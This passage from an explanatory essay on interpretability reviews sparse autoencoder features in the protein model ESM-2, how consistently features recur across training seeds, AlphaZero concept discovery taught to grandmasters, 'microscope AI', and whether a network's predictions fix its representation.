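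In the invented example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations for A, (3, 4), from one feature with activation 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If it used the neurons' own axes as features, the penalty would be 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. The same holds for B. But when A and B occur together, the penalty is 10λ with the concept directions and only 8λ with the axes. Training therefore favours the concept directions if A and B mostly occur apart. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so whether a feature corresponds to a real concept needs a separate check.

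A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model. This version has about 8 million weights and six layers, and it represents each amino acid by 320 numbers after each layer. The autoencoders expanded these to 10,240 features. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders on 5 million proteins and kept the one whose features best matched known biology.

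For the known biology, they used 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that people have annotated by hand. The concepts include binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are distinct functional or structural units within a protein. A feature counts as "on" at an amino acid if its activation exceeds a threshold, and Simon and Zou then compared where it was on with where the concept occurred:

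- **Precision** is the share of the amino acids where the feature is on that belong to the concept.
- **Recall** is the share of the concept's domains in which the feature is on at least once in the right place.
- **F1** is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

They counted recall by domain because features are often narrower than the annotations. For example, one feature picks out two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the domain's amino acids, so counting recall by amino acid would give an F1 of about 0.02. When recall is counted by domain, recall and F1 are both 1.

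A match required an F1 above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model.

| Unit | Number per layer | Most matches in a layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features of the shuffled network | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

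Hundreds of features in the shuffled control network responded to a particular kind of amino acid, but none matched a biological concept, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

The gap between 46 neurons and 2,548 features is partly because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. At most 14% of a layer's neurons matched a concept, compared with at most 25% of its features, though elsewhere the paper puts the share of features with a Swiss-Prot label below 20%. The number of concepts matched is a better measure, although having more features also gives more chances to match each concept.

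The comparison also puts neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the 320 "neurons" are positions in the stream of numbers between the layers, where no axis has a special role, so there was little reason to expect single ones to be meaningful. Second, Simon and Zou counted only high values as "on", so they would have missed a neuron that signals a concept with a very low value, as neuron 1 does for C in the invented example. Their result supports superposition in that stream, but doesn't show how readable the neurons inside the layers are.

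Simon and Zou changed some of the features to test whether ESM-2 uses them. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three of the features respond to this repeat. When the researchers raised these features at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three places further along. Raising features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the three features, but the pattern is very simple and the test covered only a few sequences.

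These figures come from a preprint by Simon and Zou, who built the tool and scored it themselves. The review mentioned above gives 2,309 features for an analysis of ESM-2. In a peer-reviewed study, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also report that autoencoders extract biologically interpretable features from such models.

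### Suggestions the features produced

If a feature is on in a protein that lacks the matching label, either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. New labels would be useful, since finding a functional pattern by experiment is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a standard database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 of them in 2025. Simon and Zou describe three cases:

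| Suggestion | Check |
|---|---|
| One protein has an unlabelled Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal ions | InterPro, another database, lists the pattern in that protein |
| One protein has an unlabelled peptidase S1 domain, found in enzymes that cut other proteins | InterPro lists the domain in that protein |
| Several bacterial enzymes have unlabelled binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium | None; Simon and Zou say that this needs further validation |

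The two confirmed suggestions were therefore missing from Swiss-Prot but already known in biology. InterPro also confirms only that the pattern is somewhere in the protein, not that it is where the feature was on. One question raised in a public review of the preprint on PREreview is whether a standard search for similar sequences would have supplied the missing Nudix label. If so, the feature revealed a gap in a database but nothing about proteins that simpler tools would have missed. The binding sites could be a real discovery, but they have not been checked.

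Other researchers have used features to propose explanations. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) looked for features that help predict a property of proteins but match no known function, and hypothesized that these features are involved in unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the method to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features associated with a high melting temperature respond to known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds. Others respond to amino acids not previously linked to stability, which the study considers candidate causes.

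Experts had to work out by hand what these features meant. A laboratory could test the candidates by replacing one of the amino acids and measuring whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature. The result would be much stronger evidence than a match in a database, because it would not depend on the network or the annotators.

### How often single neurons recur

A neuron or feature is more likely to reflect the subject if it reappears when researchers repeat the training with a new random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether neurons reappear in GPT-2, a language model design from 2019. They compared five copies of the medium-sized version that differed only in their seeds.

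For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). With so many neurons, some would match fairly well by luck, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the best correlations it produced. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other copies, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small version of GPT-2.

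These neurons are inside the layers, so this is a fairer test of single neurons than the one in ESM-2. The few that recurred usually had a clear meaning. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the correlations for most neurons were well below it.

When few neurons recur across copies of a network, an explanation of a neuron in one copy will rarely apply to another. The copies can still represent the same concepts, because each may spread a concept over different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces (flat regions such as a plane) but not the same axes within them.

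### How often autoencoder features recur

Combinations of neurons still depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed, so any differences between the resulting features came from the autoencoder.

They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For Pythia-160M, a small model, 42% of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the other eight.

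Some of the features that did not recur were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. This is another example of premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that several explanations can fit one network.

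Overlap was higher with smaller models, smaller autoencoders and longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for TopK ones. InterPLM used a small model, fairly small autoencoders and the penalty, so its features may recur more often than those from Llama. Simon and Zou did not report how many features recurred among the 20 autoencoders they trained for each layer. Reporting this would have usefully supplemented the control with shuffled weights.

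### Replies and more consistent methods

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that inconsistent features are largely avoidable. With suitable settings, the paired features of their TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of about 0.80 on a language model's activations. This average is compatible with the lower figures above because the measures differ. For example, if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but only 60% would count as shared.

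They also cite a theorem on when the directions are unique, apart from their order and scale. It applies if every input uses at most k of d features, no two such combinations give the same activations, and the data include a particular set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. Their artificial data had d = 16 and k = 3, which requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the required number has more than 360 digits. The theorem shows that the directions can be unique in principle, but it can't explain consistency at realistic sizes.

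In the artificial data, TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for autoencoders with a penalty. On real models, however, Paulo and Belrose found that the type with a penalty was more consistent than TopK. The results probably differ because Song and colleagues gave the TopK autoencoder the true number of features and the true k, which nobody knows for a real network.

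Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature found a partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in the others. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of them and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They then compared several types of autoencoder:

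| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations least accurately. Training TopK autoencoders for longer reduced the unstable share, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

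Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

Although the unstable features differed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same subspace each time. This can happen if, for example, a network places numbers around a circle. An autoencoder can describe the circle with a handful of directions, but no set of directions is better than another, so each seed can give a different set in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 features shared a plane. They caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The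 shared subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions is about 60% of those available.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features were stable. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something, and it is useful to also check whether the feature recurs.

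There are several ways to get more consistent features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many autoencoders and built a new one from those that recurred most often. After brief training, it rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Other methods tie each feature to examples in the data or force the features into a fixed order. More data also helps. In one set of autoencoders from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), 2% of features strictly matched those of a reference autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens already rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference did, so low error doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

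Features that closely match in direction may still affect the network's output differently when researchers remove them, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect.

### Consequences for the strict and loose senses

Explaining a network strictly neuron by neuron works for a minority of neurons. Some neurons in GPT-2 are readable and recur in separately trained copies, but most have no close counterpart in another copy. The waves in modular addition also recur. For large networks, the GPT-2 result supports premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that the parts of a network do not individually stand for things in the subject.

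The loose programme does better, because combinations of neurons matched far more of known biology than single neurons did. But the choice of combinations depends partly on the tool. PCA uses no random seed, so repeating it on the same activations gives the same directions, but a direction can still mix several concepts. For autoencoders, the stable features and the subspaces that the unstable ones share are safer to interpret than a single feature from one run. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one valid approximation and reporting how stable they are.

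This matters more for auditing a network than for finding biological hypotheses. An auditor who wants to know everything a network represents needs a complete list of features, which one autoencoder doesn't provide. A biologist looking for a hypothesis doesn't need a complete list, because whether an amino acid stabilises a nanobody doesn't depend on which of the autoencoder's random seeds led someone to test it. Recurrence across seeds still helps the biologist choose what to test, since laboratory tests are slow and an autoencoder can produce thousands of plausible features.

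## Chess: teaching a network's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can test ideas from a protein network in a laboratory. In chess, they can instead check whether strong players learn something from a network that they can use in new positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a promising network to learn from because it plays far better than any person and learned only by playing against itself, without human games. Any human chess idea inside it therefore can't be a copy of how people play.

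AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations before AlphaZero moves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) began with concepts that chess players already have. It defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. The simplest functions give only 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others give scores calculated by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, for features such as how freely the pieces can move.

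For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, the tool that Liu and colleagues later used to look for forces in orbit networks. They trained it on as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They repeated this after each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points in training. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network.

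For many concepts, the trained network scored high while both comparisons scored low. The scores typically rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the layers, they levelled off about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in the later layers.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's estimate of the result from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. As training went on, the weights for the pieces settled close to their conventional values in chess. By contrast, a Stockfish concept called imbalance was readable in the early layers but not in the last block, and had almost no weight in predicting the estimate. These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes them weaker evidence that the network uses these concepts than an intervention would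 be.

McGrath's team also trained AlphaZero again with other seeds. In the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they report that the concepts developed very similarly in a second run. The moves did not always agree, however. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many players now consider equally good. Four fully trained networks gave them these probabilities, before any search:

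| Reply | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Anyone who studied only the first network would think the pawn move was much better. McGrath and colleagues point out that the disagreement between runs supports the human view that neither reply is clearly superior. This doesn't refute premise 4 of the sceptical argument, which concerns networks that give the same answers, but here we do learn something about chess from the differences between seeds.

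### Finding a direction for an unknown concept

Probing for known concepts checks whether a network has learned what people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people do not have yet in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They released a first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label positions for an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues got around this by using AlphaZero's search, which produces a best line of play from a position and also lines that it rates lower. If the best line follows a plan, some quantity should be higher along it than along a worse line. They represent that quantity as a direction **v** in a layer's activations, and find it by solving

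minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. Minimising the sum favours directions that involve few neurons. (A **v** of all zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs some minimum difference between the two sides.)

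An invented layer of three neurons shows how it works, with a minimum difference of 1:

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 2, −1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 4, 1.5) | (1, 3, 1) | (−0.5, 1, 0.5) |

The solution is **v** = (0, 1, 0), which gives differences of 2 and 1. Only the second neuron is higher along the better line at both steps. With two steps and thousands of neurons, many directions would fit, so Schut and colleagues added conditions from worse lines that branch off later. They also reversed the inequality to find plans meant to prevent something.

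To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength.

The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with 17,184 from grandmasters' games. In one late layer of 16,384 neurons, the activations for the human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. Each concept is a single direction, but the representation it belongs to is not low-dimensional by this count. The count is crude because it includes every independent direction, however little the positions vary along it.

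Schut and colleagues take the extra 412 dimensions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. They say a simple difference in variety is unlikely to explain the gap, because the raw inputs for the two sets of games spanned almost the same number of dimensions (728 and 730). But two sets of games can span the same input dimensions and still contain quite different combinations of pieces, so the extra dimensions are only indirect evidence of new concepts.

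### The teachability filter

Most directions found this way are of no interest. They may represent known ideas or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it:

1. Collect "prototypes", which are positions where the direction separates AlphaZero's best line from a worse one.
2. Choose a student. This is the latest version of AlphaZero from earlier in training whose preferred move matches the final version's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
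3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test how often the two networks prefer the same move on the remaining prototypes.

The control was the same student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster on unseen prototypes than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

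The students taught with the prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did. The prototypes may therefore be better teaching material in general, and the particular concept may account for only part of the gain. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### The novelty filter

The second filter compares a concept with the directions found in each set of games. Schut and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the main directions of the activations for human games and for AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt **v** as well as possible from the first k directions of each set:

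novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero's directions).

For example, suppose **v** = (0.6, 0.8), the only human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's only direction is (0, 1). The human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k tested. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving a little under 2% of the original candidates.

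The novelty filter may pass concepts that grandmasters already know. Schut and colleagues found the concepts in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage over directions from human games in reconstructing them. The human games also record only what people played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play, perhaps because opponents avoid it.

### The grandmasters' test

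Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and each received different concepts. The study had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in each puzzle, which gave a baseline.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

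Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

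(The paper gives 6 points for the fourth player, which would be one extra puzzle out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

These numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too low, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain may still be significant, but by much less than the reported figures imply. A simpler calculation also suggests weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten nonzero changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

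The lack of a human control group is a bigger problem. The student networks had one, but the paper describes no players who saw other material between the two tests. Schut and colleagues admit that the second phase may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of zero suggests that this player still had room to adjust to the kind of move the puzzles required. Part of the gain could also be luck, since a very low first score tends to be followed by a higher one.

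A better design would teach each player one concept, then test them on that concept and on another that AlphaZero also handles unusually. If both scores rose equally, the player would have learned something about AlphaZero's style or about the test, rather than the taught concept. The evidence supports only a proof of concept, which is how Schut and colleagues describe their result.

The study also doesn't show how much interpretability helped the players learn. They saw only positions and moves, not directions in activation space, and people had long been learning from AlphaZero's published games. The directions were used to choose the examples. Measuring how much this choice helped would require giving other grandmasters equally difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without looking inside the network.

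### A concept without a name

One concept illustrates what the players had to learn. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White then stands better, but would be losing if Black's pawn had not advanced.

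In the second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. They solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept in both plans is using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they admit that this may not capture it and that the exact common element is unclear. They also graphed how the direction relates to named concepts and found a link to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, though such links only relate the concept to familiar ideas and do not define it.

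Whether this counts as understanding chess depends on what we want to use the understanding for. Chess teachers routinely use sets of puzzles on one theme, and a player can recognise a kind of position without being able to describe it. If the grandmasters can now find such plans at the board without the network, it seems reasonable to call this knowledge of chess, even though they can't put it into words.

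But knowledge that hasn't been put into words is much harder to check. A player who solves two more puzzles may have learned AlphaZero's concept, a rough substitute for it, or only a habit of considering strange queen moves. Nobody can tell from a set of examples where the concept stops applying, and a grandmaster can't teach it except by showing the examples again. By contrast, anyone can write down the correction rule that physicists recovered for nuclear masses and compare its predictions with new measurements. The chess result therefore adds less to public knowledge, even if the players' gains were real.

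### Microscope AI

Schut and colleagues used a network to teach people, which is close to a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) calls it "microscope AI". Olah suggests training a model to predict data, using interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and leaving people to act on those findings. This would be an alternative to building agents, systems that act in the world by themselves, which many people expect advanced AI to be.

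The proposal is to use a model as a microscope, to learn what it knows, rather than as an oracle, for its answers. Olah's example is Google Translate, which people use as an oracle when they have it translate a sentence. Using it as a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages it has built up.

This would require far better tools than those used on AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues tested 13 concepts, and nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's skill those cover. Olah hopes researchers can eventually turn a network into something like readable computer code, which might be as long as an operating system's but would be faithful to what the network does. The tools would also have to be reliable. Olah's hopes for auditing networks depend on the network not actively deceiving the tools, and using them as a microscope would seem to depend on this too.

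Hubinger notes that many people working on AI safety doubt that interpretability this strong is possible. Olah replies that networks do seem to learn meaningful features, and that these were clearer in stronger image networks than in weaker ones. He expects this trend to continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would remain sharp but become alien to people. AlphaZero plays chess well above human level, and its concepts fit that description fairly well. World champions could apply some of them after seeing a few examples, though the researchers struggled to describe them.

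The other main objection is that microscopes would lose out to agents, because an agent can act at once, while people using a microscope first have to read, understand and decide. According to Hubinger, Olah largely agrees and has more hope for other uses of interpretability. Olah thinks microscopes might still have a role if the machine learning field came to value understanding over benchmark scores. Hubinger adds that a group of developers with a strong lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

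The proposal looks more competitive in chess than it would elsewhere. Grandmasters prepare by using engines to find the best move, which is oracle use, but they may not consult an engine during a game, so they have a strong reason to learn its concepts. An engineer or a doctor can usually use the machine's answer directly and has less to gain from studying how the machine produced it.

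## Whether a network's predictions fix its representation and its explanation

Networks that make the same predictions can have different representations, and several explanations can fit a single network. Both possibilities limit Olah's microscope, which would be most useful if each network held one definite body of knowledge and there were one right way to read it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations leave only one possible value for it. Researchers have applied this idea to both problems, with more encouraging results for representations than for explanations.

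### Equal predictions and linear maps

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that give a probability to each possible answer, as image classifiers and language models do. Such a network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), just before its last step. Each answer y also has a list of M numbers, g(y). The network multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities:

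p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers y′.

Suppose two such networks give the same probabilities for every input. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under one further condition, their representations f and f′ differ only by a linear map, which means that a single matrix turns f(x) into f′(x) for every x. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two answers, y and y₀, and divide one probability by the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x).
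2. The two networks give equal probabilities, so (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) · f′(x) = (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x).
3. Repeat this for M different answers y, and make the differences the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. This gives L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).
4. Invert L′ᵀ to get f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

L and L′ must also be invertible, which requires the M differences to point in independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 answers.

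In this invented example with M = 2, the second network replaces each input's list (u, v) with (u + v, v) and adjusts the answers' lists to match:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | |
| Answer A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Answer B | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Answer C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |

An invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight, and a linear probe can read the same quantities from both networks. But the map can change distances, angles and which directions vary most, so a circle in one network may be an ellipse in another. In the invented layer of three neurons from the start, PC1 explained 99.8% of the variance. If another network stretched PC2 a hundredfold and its last step shrank it back by the same factor, the predictions would be the same, but the old PC1 would explain only about 5% of the variance. Equal predictions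 can therefore fix how many independent directions a representation has, but not whether a few of them dominate. Weight decay removes some of this freedom, as it did when it set the spacing along the axis of the nuclear helix, but that constraint comes from training rather than from the predictions.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem covers only the representation just before the last step. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the four models' last layers matched each other much better than three earlier layers did. Most of the circles and helices in arithmetic and nuclear physics came from the embeddings, at the input end of the network.

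Some tasks also have too few answers to meet the diversity condition. Zhong and colleagues used a width of 128 for many of their networks, so the condition would require at least 129 answers, but addition modulo 59 has only 59. The nuclear networks output a single number instead of probabilities. Matching outputs therefore fix only one weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and the activations can differ in every other direction.

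The theorem also requires equal probabilities, while premise 4 of the sceptical argument is only about equal answers. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but with different logits, and therefore different probabilities. So they are not a counterexample to the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that they differ.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely ordinary training approaches the ideal. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, a linear map closely aligned the representations of two separately trained networks. On a harder task with photographs, the agreement improved with more training, more data and more neurons per layer (from 64 to 8,192).

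### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* whether nearly equal probabilities are enough to make the networks' representations similar. The usual measure of the difference between the probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers, where p and q are the two networks' probabilities for each answer. It is zero if they agree exactly.

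Invented probabilities for a photograph of a cat show why a small divergence may not be enough:

| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Dog | 0.00009 | 0.00001 |
| Lorry | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, because the networks' predictions differ only on answers that both give very low probability. But the first network gives a dog nine times the probability of a lorry, and the second does the reverse. The logarithm of the dog-to-lorry ratio is therefore about 2.2 for the first network and −2.2 for the second, and the proof depends on such logarithms.

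Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks that exploit this gap. Every answer's list g(y) has the same length, ρ, and each input's list points most nearly towards the right answer. The second network arranges the answers in a different order and moves the inputs along with them. As ρ grows, both networks become almost certain of the right answers, but their representations stay as different as before. The last column gives the average correlation between the representations after the best linear maps, where 1 would be a perfect match:

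| ρ | KL divergence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two networks can therefore both be almost perfect and have unrelated representations. Nobody trained these pairs, so they show what is possible, not what usually happens. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on ten classes. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so their predictions were very different. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes.

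A stricter measure of how close two networks' predictions are can guarantee that their representations are similar. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely answers count as well. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the networks' M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where identical representations score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. The trained image classifiers were too far apart for that. In simulated tasks with 20 seeds per setting, however, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

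### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose the much broader hypothesis that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows.

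They tested this by comparing networks that had seen only pictures with networks that had seen only text:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, find the ten others that lie closest to it in the vision model. For its caption, find the ten closest captions in the language model.
3. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same. If three are, the score for that pair is 0.3. Average the scores.
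4. Repeat this for every pair of layers and keep the highest average.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those in the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, far above the 10/1,023, or about 0.01, that two unrelated representations would score for a given pair of layers. But even at the highest score, more than eight of every ten neighbours differed on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

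They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the ideal case, the product f(a) · f(b) for two observations approaches, up to a constant,

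ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than by chance. If each occurs in 10% of moments and both occur in 4%, the value is ln(0.04/0.01) ≈ 1.39. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same value, provided every event has exactly one picture and one description. Real descriptions leave things out. In line with this, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement.

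Huh and colleagues say their argument for the hypothesis holds only for systems that must do well at many tasks. A system with one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure, may find shortcuts or use a representation "detached from reality". The networks for modular addition and binding energy are narrower still. The hypothesis is consistent with the finding that nuclear networks predicted better when they learned several quantities together, but the argument does not cover a network trained on only one.

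### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways that size alone can make networks look alike. First, some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Second, deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs will be higher by chance.

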